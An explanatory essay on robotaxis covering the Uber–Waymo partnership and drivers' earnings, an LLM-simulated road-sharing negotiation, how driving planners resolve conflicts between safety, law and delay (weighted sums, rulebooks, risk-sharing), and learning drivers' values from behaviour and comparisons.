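A ride-hailing platform has more control than an aviation regulator because every booking passes through its software. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber's partnership with Waymo ended in that city in 2026. The partnership continues in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber was still the only app for booking a Waymo car in early November (EconoTimes, *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*). Waymo will open its own app there in January 2028, and *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies* (Huang, 2026) gives May 2028 as the contract's expected end.

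Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026) explains the matching rules. Uber may offer a Waymo car to a rider who requests one of four standard services, such as UberX. Unless the rider accepts, Uber sends a driver. The price is the same either way. Larger cars, shared rides and the premium service remain with drivers. These rules protect the rider's choice, but they don't specify which requests Uber offers to robotaxis first, and that order largely determines what is left for drivers.

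A platform has a financial reason to favour robotaxis because, once it has paid for one, an extra trip costs it little, while a driver takes a share of every fare. But drivers can leave, and models of mixed fleets commonly treat robotaxis as committed capacity while assuming that drivers join only if they expect to earn at least as much as they could elsewhere, as *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026) describes. In the simplest version, if robotaxis take the best trips, drivers leave until the average earnings of those who remain recover to about what they could earn elsewhere. The lasting damage is that there are fewer drivers and fewer available cars.

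*Uber's Conundrum*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a simulation by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin of robotaxis joining a ride-hailing platform in New York. The simulation used 1.1 million trips taken between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days in January 2020. With 13,000 human-driven cars and no robotaxis, 93% of people who requested a ride got one. As robotaxis arrived, the platform gave them priority, and drivers left faster than robotaxis replaced them. When service fell below a threshold, the platform favoured drivers again until it had enough robotaxis to do without them. With 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers, 84% of people who requested a ride got one.

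Service fell unevenly, by about 5% in Times Square and 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. Average waits grew by about a minute in Times Square and by 20 minutes, the longest wait the simulation allowed, in some outlying areas. A fair division between drivers and robotaxis therefore also has to consider riders, and max-min would focus on those in Stapleton. The result depends on the assumed fleet sizes and on a platform that puts profit first, so it shows a risk rather than a forecast.

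Evidence from real cities is mixed. Much of it comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings. In data up to the end of 2025, Gridwise Analytics (2026) found that drivers' trips per hour fell 5.32% in five cities with robotaxis, compared with 2.56% nationwide. For a driver who used to complete two trips an hour, the difference is about one trip every 18 hours. In earlier Gridwise figures, reported by The Rideshare Guy, hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in four robotaxi cities but rose 1.0% in markets without robotaxis.

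More recent data are more favorable to the platforms. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. The share of fares that platforms kept fell 17.6% in the five cities and rose 6.9% in the rest of the country. Bonuses in those cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip while other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18, a combined gain of $0.70. In San Francisco, drivers earned 16% more per quarter. However, Tidmarsh (2026), who also draws on Gridwise, reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

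Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market. Quarterly earnings also leave out drivers who quit, and can rise because the remaining drivers work longer hours.

Uber's own account is more favourable. In *Uber says it's doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*, Molla reports that its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that driver earnings in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta had outpaced the rest of the United States. Khosrowshahi has also said that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers in Austin and Atlanta, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). If so, earnings per driver could hold up while the total work for drivers shrinks, and those who lose out would include people Uber never recruited.

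The Atlanta drivers' union reports lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits between them, but it relies on members' anecdotes and screenshots and has no combined data. According to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026), the union has proposed a charge of $0.50 to $1 a ride to help drivers retrain, and a ban on robotaxi pick-ups at the city's airport. The charge would let robotaxis take the trips and compensate the drivers who lose them, while the ban would reserve airport pick-ups for human drivers.

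Uber proposed a quota in New Jersey that would require people to drive at least 85% of a platform's trips during a three-year pilot, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The quota would protect drivers' share of the work, but not their pay per trip. It would also put a rival that has only robotaxis at a disadvantage. Uber argues that a network with both human drivers and robotaxis can cover places that robotaxis don't serve. This argument is consistent with the New York simulation, but it also suits Uber's commercial interests. In its policy paper, Uber concedes that some drivers will lose their work, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push*.

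### What if the two sides bargain?

Once Waymo has its own app in Austin and Atlanta, no single platform will dispatch all the cars, and any division of the work will depend on competition, regulation or negotiation. *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) simulated a negotiation over a different resource, road width. One side represented all the autonomous vehicles and the other all the human-driven ones. A language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, played both sides, with no human participants.

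In each round, each side publicly claimed a share of the road. If the claims totaled 100% or less, the talks ended and each side received its claim, with any unclaimed space left unused. After five rounds without agreement, each side received a share proportional to the density of its traffic. Every extra round reduced the value of the final shares by 10%.

The researchers ran 1,080 trials, covering 45 traffic mixes, four combinations of aggressive and fair instructions, and versions with and without background knowledge about traffic, with three repeats of each. With that knowledge, the two extreme combinations gave these results:

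| | Both aggressive | Both fair |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 135 | 135 |
| Agreements | 43 | 134 |
| Agreements per trial | 31.85% | 99.26% |
| Agreements that used more than 80% of the road | 42 | 98 |
| Rate per agreement | 97.67% | 73.13% |
| Rate per trial | 31.11% | 72.59% |

Fair bargainers nearly always agreed, but in 36 of their 134 agreements they left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed. A larger share of the aggressive pairs' agreements used the road well, but the fair pairs reached more than twice as many such agreements per trial. Neither rate includes the fallback, which assigns the whole road when a pair fails to agree. Aggressive pairs that failed to agree therefore wasted time but left no road unassigned, and by the fifth round the discount had cut their shares to about 66% of their original value.

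The fallback could also reward stubbornness. In one deadlock, autonomous vehicles had a density of 0.7 and human-driven ones 0.2. The autonomous side lowered its claim from 85% to 65% while the human side raised its own from 30% to 50%, so the total stayed at 115%. The proportional split then gave the autonomous side about 78%, more than its final claim. As with Nash's rule, the outcome without an agreement affects which side has reason to make one.

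Agreement also depended on which side had the fair instructions. It reached 83.70% when only the autonomous side had them, but 54.81% when only the human side did. One likely reason is that the background text described human drivers as needing more space because they react more slowly. The supposedly fair human side used this to justify larger claims. Without the text, the gap narrowed from about 29 percentage points to 16. The instructions for the aggressive side also differed slightly between the two set-ups, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

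Since one small model produced every claim, these percentages are weak evidence of how drivers or robotaxi companies would negotiate. The result about background knowledge is more useful to a designer. The instructions specified a division "fair to both" sides without defining fairness, so the model could base the shares on either numbers or need.

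## What should an agent do when its values conflict?

A robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane. To pass the van, it has to cross a solid centre line into the opposite lane, where a cyclist is riding towards it. Its designers want it to protect the cyclist, obey traffic law and avoid delay. Even if they have defined all three precisely, no manoeuvre fully achieves them all. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, has these options, with invented figures:

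| Option | Short of a 1.5 m gap to the cyclist | Crosses the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 0.5 m | yes | 0 s |
| Let the cyclist by, then pass | 0 m | yes | 20 s |
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 m | no | 120 s |

Most drivers would probably let the cyclist by and then pass. Britain's Highway Code allows them to cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. If the local law makes no such exception, the car must break a rule, keep its passengers waiting or crowd the cyclist.

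### Weighted sums

The simplest design adds everything up. The planner gives each option a cost and picks the cheapest:

cost = a × metres short + b × line crossed + delay in seconds

Here "line crossed" is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the weights a and b set how much the gap and crossing the line matter compared with a second of delay.

| Weights | Pass now | Let the cyclist by | Wait for the van | Choice |
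|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 60, b = 95 | 125 | 115 | 120 | Let the cyclist by |
| a = 60, b = 105 | 135 | 125 | 120 | Wait for the van |
| a = 36, b = 95 | 113 | 115 | 120 | Pass now |

Raising the weight on the line by about a tenth makes the car stay behind the van. Lowering the weight on the gap makes it pass the cyclist with a one-metre gap. The second switch happens at a = 40, where half a metre of the cyclist's space is worth exactly 20 seconds of the passengers' time. Few people would accept that trade-off if asked, but an engineer who adjusts the weights until the test drives look smooth may set it without noticing.

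A weighted sum always produces an answer, and it sensibly lets an agent commit a trivial infraction to avoid a long delay. But a long enough delay can outweigh anything. Suppose a stream of cyclists will take 60 seconds to go by and the van will stay for ten minutes. With the weights in the first row, the sums become 125, 155 and 600, so the car passes now.

### Hard constraints

Engineers can prevent this by forbidding some options outright. If the car must never leave a cyclist less than 1.5 m and must never cross a solid line, it has to wait for the van to move. If the van has broken down, the car is stuck until somebody tows the van away. The engineers might then add a third constraint, that the car must never block a lane for more than a minute, but then every option breaks a constraint and the planner can't choose any of them.

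In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) avoid the problem by treating every outcome as feasible. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. A speed rule can count the seconds a car spends above the limit. A collision rule can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so slowing down still reduces the violation when a car can't avoid a crash.

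Engineers at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck, took a similar approach. The planner in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) has hard limits only on acceleration, steering and speed. Avoiding a collision is a soft requirement with the largest penalty. A planner that finds no collision-free path still needs a way to compare the severity of possible crashes.

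### Priority orders and rulebooks

With a strict priority order, the planner still measures how well each option satisfies each rule, but it does not trade one rule off against another. It compares the options on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. Engineers call this order lexicographic because a dictionary sorts words the same way.

Suppose the car behind the van ranks the gap to the cyclist first, then the line, then delay. Passing now is worst on the gap, so the car rejects it. The other two options tie on the gap, and waiting for the van is better on the line, so the car waits, whether for two minutes or two hours. If delay ranks above the line instead, the car lets the cyclist by and then passes the van. Under either ranking, no amount of delay can justify taking the cyclist's space, but the designers have to rank every pair of rules, including pairs on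 which they have no settled view.

Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy developed rulebooks, which are sets of rules with a partial ranking, so some pairs of rules can stay unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less than y does. Outcome x is strictly better if it is also true that y is not at least as good as x.

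Suppose the rulebook puts the gap at the top, with the line and delay below it and unranked against each other. Then the comparisons are:

- Letting the cyclist by is strictly better than passing now. It does worse on delay but better on the gap, which ranks higher.
- Waiting for the van is strictly better than passing now, for the same reason.
- Neither of these two options is at least as good as the other. Letting the cyclist by does worse on the line, waiting does worse on delay, and they tie on the gap.

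The rulebook therefore excludes passing now and leaves the other options unranked. They aren't tied, because a tie would require equal scores on every rule. The manufacturer or a local authority can later rank the line rule against the delay rule.

Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse a rulebook's existing strict preferences: ranking a previously unranked pair of rules, merging equally ranked rules into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. A country could therefore fix the highest-ranked rules and let manufacturers complete the rulebook. For example, a manufacturer that added passenger comfort as the lowest rule could not make it better to pass now.

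Merging rules can bring weights back, because equally ranked rules may be combined with a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that a weighted sum corresponds to a rulebook in which every rule has equal rank. If the designers merge the line and delay rules with a weighted sum, they are again choosing between 95 and 105.

Rules become harder to prioritize as their number grows. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but the company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs. The company expected to sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which would make only 66 pairs. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, also lets users reorder whole groups of rules for different situations.

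### When the top rule decides everything

The lower rules mattered in the example because two of the options tied, with a gap of zero. If the top rule instead measured the probability of hitting the cyclist, the options would almost never tie, so the lower rules would almost never matter. The car might wait two hours behind the van to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the cyclist.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold. A rule's score becomes max(risk − threshold, 0), so all options with risk below the threshold tie and can be compared on the next rule. Someone has to set the threshold and choose how to measure risk, and the choice of measure matters just as much.

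In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, a car doing 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. Some of them may take braking as an invitation to cross. The example measures the severity of a collision by the square of the car's speed:

| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Severity if so | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
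| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed, move over 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has nearly eight times the expected severity of holding speed, because it leads more people to step into the road, but its worst case is less severe. Designers who all truthfully say that safety comes first could still choose different actions. One who accepts a 0.1% chance of collision will have the car hold its speed. One who doesn't will have it stop or move over, depending on how much lane deviation is acceptable.

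### Can weights imitate a strict order?

Planning under a strict priority order is slow. A planner with three priority levels has to solve four optimisation problems in turn, and it may need a new plan 10 to 100 times a second. Engineers therefore often use one weighted sum with widely separated weights, such as 100 for safety, 10 for legality and 1 for comfort, and hope that it gives the same answer.

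The van example shows why it may not. For the line to take priority over delay, its weight must exceed the number of seconds that crossing would save. Crossing saves 100 seconds if the van will leave in two minutes and 580 if it will leave in ten, so a weight just large enough for the first case is too small for the second.

In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) worked out when the two methods agree for a broad class of planning problems, and tested the result in driving simulations. In nine of eleven types of scenario, the weights they calculated were nearly equal across the levels, far from 100:10:1. No single set of weights reproduced the strict order for a whole drive, and a set that did so at one planning step typically failed to at the next.

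Their earlier planner has a further weakness because it squares each violation. At the van, the penalty for a 10 cm shortfall in the gap would be one twenty-fifth of the penalty for a 50 cm shortfall, so small violations would carry almost no penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squares because they make the calculations more reliable, and they acknowledge that the weights only bias the planner towards its priorities. A large enough benefit to a lower priority can therefore still outweigh a violation of a higher one.

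In 150 simulated scenarios built from Waymo's public driving data, the planner's average compliance with sixteen safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. The gap was larger for some rules, including keeping off surfaces a car shouldn't drive on (2.9 points) and obeying the speed limit (2.3 points), mostly because of the hardest scenarios.

### Declaring the limits in advance

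A fixed ranking of values may also be wrong for some situations. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a passenger who may put punctuality above saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, but reverse the order on a leisure trip. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes declaring where each ranking applies.

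Manufacturers already declare an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds in which an automated vehicle can work safely. A value-aligned operational design domain adds a full or partial ranking of the goals that the car may sacrifice without asking anyone. It also adds conditions for entering the domain, staying in it and leaving it, each with a required level of confidence. The exit conditions specify who takes over.

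In the paper's motorway example, the car may trade emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow against one another, and the driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time. If the car becomes 85% confident that it will exceed that limit, it asks the driver. In the van example, a designer might let the car accept a delay of up to 60 seconds but never reduce the gap it leaves for the cyclist. If the car became 80% confident that the van would stay longer than that, it would ask a remote operator whether to cross the solid line.

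The car first has to recognise that its values conflict. Rakow and colleagues call an agent's capacity to recognise, reason about and act on such tensions "conflict sensitivity". In the formal model they adopt, an agent faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, none of its options clearly serves its goals best. If those beliefs are wrong, the car can find a conflict that doesn't exist, for example when it hasn't registered that the cyclist has stopped to let it through. It can also miss a real conflict, as when it passes her at a legal distance without detecting that this frightens her.

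Designers can respond to that second error by adding sensing that recognises discomfort, disabling close passes, or relaxing the goal of saving time. To find such cases before release, they would simulate encounters using rough assumptions about what people value, show the resulting conflicts to cyclists and others, and revise the assumptions. After release, the car would log its encounters so that engineers could investigate complaints. A log of only speed and distance may not explain a complaint caused by spray from a wet road.

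Rakow and colleagues report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that a car could detect these conflicts in time or that a handover would go well. They also leave open what counts as upholding a value. They suggest, for example, requiring that environmental concerns come before efficiency for more than half the distance travelled, but a car could meet that target by putting the environment first only where this barely reduces efficiency, while ignoring the environment where it matters.

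### Spreading the risk

So far the cyclist's safety has been a single score. Waiting behind the van also carries risk, because another car may hit the robotaxi from behind. Some choices therefore move risk from one person to another. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner built at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) to distribute that risk fairly.

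The planner generates many possible paths. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but deliberately excludes age and gender. The planner considers paths above a maximum acceptable risk only if no acceptable path exists. Among the acceptable paths, it picks the one with the best combined score for risk, travel time and comfort.

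The risk part of that cost combines four principles:

risk cost = w₁ × (average risk − responsibility discount) + w₂ × average difference in risk + w₃ × worst possible harm

The average term favours the least total risk, and the differences term favours spreading risk equally. The third term protects whoever could be hurt most, however unlikely the crash, by raising that harm to a power the designer chooses. The responsibility discount gives less weight, but never zero, to the risk to people who created the danger, such as a cyclist riding on the wrong side of the road.

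The principles can work against one another. Here are the average and the difference for two people at the van, with invented risks and equal weights:

| Option | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Wait behind the van | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Wait, but edge out over the line | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

Edging out endangers the cyclist and makes nobody safer, yet it has the lowest sum. Other figures can give the same result. With n road users, raising the lowest risk by 1 adds 1/n to the average risk but takes 2/n off the average difference, as long as that risk remains the lowest. The worst-harm term may offset this, since a cyclist is easily hurt, but it isn't certain to. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) made a related objection in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According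 to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they argued that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people to much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

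In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. TUM announced plans to test the software on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

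Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner for calculating everyone's risk from the car's point of view. The robotaxi may have tracked the cyclist for several seconds, but she sees only a van until the car appears from behind it. Their own planner therefore estimates how predictable the car is to each other road user. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a car that considered only its own risk with one that weighted its own and other people's risk equally. The second car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it endangered its own passengers without consistently making others much safer.

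These percentages describe the planner's own risk scores, not injuries. The other vehicles again didn't react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other people were about the car. The results show that a planner can shift risk in the intended direction while making its passengers only modestly worse off, but they don't yet show that it would do so among real cyclists.

### Does a ranking hide a political choice?

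Ranking the cyclist's gap above delay decides whose interests give way, even though it looks like an engineering decision. Less visible choices also do this, such as setting the gap at 1.5 m and counting only delay to the robotaxi's passengers, not to a bus stuck behind it. A critic could fairly say that the ranking presents a dispute over road space as a technical specification.

But a car with no written ranking still does something when it meets the van, and its priorities are then hidden in its weights or training data. People can at least object to a written ranking, as they can to the formula for following distance.

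In one test, Censi and colleagues led a planner to believe that a crash was unavoidable, with one vehicle coming towards it in its own lane and another in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to brake and it would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above the rest, it stayed in its lane and accepted the faster crash. Many people would reject a rule that puts the company's liability above the severity of a crash, and they can do so here because the rule is written down.

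This answers the charge of hiding better than it answers the charge of politics. Censi and colleagues concede the second charge, and argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their weights to "social consensus" but don't say how a society would reach one, which is a problem of aggregation.

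Inspection also requires more than a list of priorities. The cyclist can't learn much from "safety first" without the thresholds, the scoring formulas and the list of options the planner considered, and companies may not want to publish those. NuTonomy cautioned that its published examples were not the precise specification it used. Logs like the Torc planner's can help, because they record at every step which rules the planner broke and by how much. A regulator could also test two manufacturers' cars behind the same delivery van, lengthening the delay until each car crossed the line or crowded the cyclist. This would show how much delay each car tolerates before doing either, even if its maker had never written down that trade-off.

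## Can machines learn these values from human behaviour?

A regulator can work out a robotaxi's priorities from its choices by lengthening the delay behind a delivery van until the car crosses the line. Engineers can study people in the same way. If a driver usually waits 20 seconds for a cyclist but rarely waits two minutes for a van, her choices are evidence of how she weighs the cyclist's space, the law and her own time. If software could infer those weights, designers would not have to pick them by hand.

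### Inferring weights from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give software an objective, and the software finds behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for an objective that would explain it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a choice model that later work still uses. A person takes route i with probability

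P(i) = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all available routes)

The score is a weighted sum of the route's features, such as time and fuel. Under this model, people usually take the route with the best score but sometimes take a worse one.

A two-route example comes from Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, published in the journal Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems. A trip through the city centre costs 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, while the motorway costs 2.1 and 1.2. The motorway is therefore 0.3 slower but saves 0.8 of fuel. If a driver gives time a weight of a and fuel a weight of b, the choice model becomes

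ln(motorway trips / city trips) = 0.8b − 0.3a

Suppose she takes the motorway on 60 trips out of 100. The left side is then ln(1.5), or 0.405, and many pairs of weights fit. For example, she might give time a weight of 2 and fuel 1.26, or time 0 and fuel 0.51. Suppose roadworks then make the motorway 0.5 slower instead of 0.3, and she takes it on only 40 trips out of 100. This gives a second equation, −0.405 = 0.8b − 0.5a, and the only weights that satisfy both are a = 4.05 and b = 2.03. She therefore weighs a unit of time twice as heavily as a unit of fuel. Observing more trips without the roadworks could not have shown this.

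Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Drivers evidently care about more than time, though the improvement is modest. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied the same approach to recorded motorway driving and learned different objectives for different drivers.

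### Learning from comparisons

Recorded choices show what people pick, but not how they rank the options they reject. A driver who always lets a cyclist by before passing a van has never shown whether she would rather crowd the cyclist or wait two minutes. A machine may need to know this when her usual choice is unavailable.

Preference-based learning deals with this by asking people to compare options, then fitting an objective to their answers. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is the route formula with only two options:

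P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The software adjusts the scores until the probabilities match the answers as closely as possible.

### Separating meaning from weight

The 2026 journal paper uses both methods because it separates two things to learn: what a value means in a particular setting, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call its grounding, and how much weight each person gives it, which they call the person's value system. Two travellers may agree that the motorway is the greener route and still choose differently. The software learns the grounding from comparisons, such as which of two routes is greener, and then infers each person's weights from behaviour. This approach assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value.

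The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). After training on 10,000 comparisons, the software ranked new pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98% of the time. It then recovered the weights the simulated firefighters gave to the two values to within about 0.002.

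The second simulation, Roadworld, uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Drivers weigh sustainability (fuel), comfort and efficiency (time). The software learned the meanings almost perfectly and reproduced the drivers' route choices exactly, but it often got the weights wrong. These are four of the ten cases:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | New pairs ranked correctly |
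|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The driver in the first row cares nothing about fuel, but the software gives fuel a weight of 0.15. In this network, driving on fast roads also tends to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry chooses much the same routes as one who cares about the environment. The mistake is harmless while that pattern holds. But electric cars generally use less energy at town speeds than on a motorway. If the same software chose routes for an electric robotaxi, it could send this driver along slower roads to save energy, which she doesn't care about.

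These tests were also easier than real life. For each comparison, the researchers used the true objective to calculate exactly how much better one option was. They inferred the weights from the simulated agents' full decision rules instead of a sample of trips. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the researchers say they have not yet tried it on real sequences of decisions.

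Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues had tried a related method on simpler real choices in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025). In the data, 388 Swiss travellers each chose between two train routes nine times. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, but put practically all the weight on comfort. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where those criteria conflicted, the software could rate either route as more comfortable, so it may have attributed choices to comfort that had other causes.

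Dividing the travellers into three groups raised the match to 84.5%. About 262 people gave most weight to comfort, 88 to time and 38 to cost. Business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as overall. One average set of weights would have hidden these groups. A railway with a single timetable would still have to choose between the groups, by voting or some other method.

All of these models use weighted sums, so they share the weakness seen in the van example, where a long enough delay can outweigh the cyclist's space. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes the standard driver model as a rational agent that maximises such a sum. If a real driver treats the cyclist's safety as non-negotiable, the software will record a large weight instead of a limit.

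### What no driver has demonstrated

A traffic signal sets how long other people wait. No driver does this, so recordings of driving contain no examples of doing it well. Recordings do show how much each driver dislikes waiting, and an engineer could add up these dislikes and minimise the total. At the airport exit, the engineer would then choose the timetable with waits of 10 and 2 minutes. But minimising the total was the engineer's decision, and the drivers' behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to making the waits equal.

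The same gap appears in automated driving. Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control* that most designs for automated car-following maximise the automated vehicle's own benefit and largely ignore other traffic. They set out to build a controller that also considers the cars behind. No driver has had to choose one policy for 4,000 cars at once, as the engineers of a robotaxi fleet do.

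Comparisons are more useful here because people can judge an arrangement they have never operated. An airport with two queues could ask travellers whether they prefer a 7-minute wait in both, or 10 minutes in one and 2 in the other. It would have to ask without telling them which queue they would be in, since anyone who knew they would be in the slower one would have an obvious reason to choose the equal waits.

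### Careless driving in the data

Recorded driving includes speeding and inattention, which cause different problems for software that learns from it. A driver who speeds may want to go that fast, so the software can infer her preference correctly and still learn something the designers don't want. A driver who drifts towards a cyclist while reading a message has expressed no preference, but the software treats the drift as a choice.

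Even occasional inattention can distort the result. Suppose a driver leaves a cyclist a wide gap on 95% of passes when she is attentive, but is distracted on one pass in ten and then leaves a wide or narrow gap with equal probability. Overall, she leaves a wide gap on 90.5% of passes. If the gap is the only difference between the two options, the weight she appears to give it is proportional to ln(wide passes / narrow passes), which falls from 2.94 to 2.25, or by 23%. For a more careful driver, who leaves a wide gap on 99% of attentive passes, the same distraction lowers the apparent weight by 40%. The model allows for some bad choices, but it can't distinguish a careful person who is sometimes distracted from one who cares less.

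The obvious remedy is to filter the data, much as Britain's draft principles call for comparisons to use drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Speeding is easy to remove if the recording includes speed and the map includes speed limits. Inattention is harder to detect, because a record of a car's position doesn't show where the driver was looking. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of their taxi trips because the trips were too short, too circular or too noisy, not because they were badly driven.

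Filtering also requires somebody to decide what good driving is before the software learns it, and that decision can remove useful evidence. If engineers delete every trip in which a driver crossed a solid line, the remaining trips can't show when careful people think crossing is justified, and the robotaxi behind the van needs that information.

### When drivers adapt to the machines

Even perfectly filtered recordings of people driving among people may mislead, because drivers may treat machines differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars. They compared drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo car with drivers who cut in ahead of other people nearby:

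| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap to the car behind | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The typical gap ahead of the Waymo car was 2 metres shorter, and still 1.7 metres shorter when the researchers compared cars at similar speeds. They regard this as a greater risk, but the table is less clear, because the very shortest gaps were rarer ahead of the Waymo car and the cars cutting in were usually pulling away from it. The study also counts only the gaps drivers took, so part of the difference could come from which gaps were available.

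Evidence on car-following is similarly mixed. *MetaFollower* (2024) summarises a study of Waymo's data in which people kept shorter time gaps behind automated vehicles and drove more smoothly. Alhuraish and colleagues cite work on Waymo's data that also found shorter gaps, but more erratic driving. The shorter gaps seem fairly consistent, but their effect on safety is unsettled.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the shorter gaps. Some drivers may exploit a car that they know will give way, while others may have noticed that it brakes reliably and judge the risk to be lower. Under the second explanation, the drivers' values haven't changed, because they accept the same risk as before but at a shorter distance. An objective expressed as the probability of a collision might therefore remain valid after the robotaxis arrived, but one expressed in metres would not.

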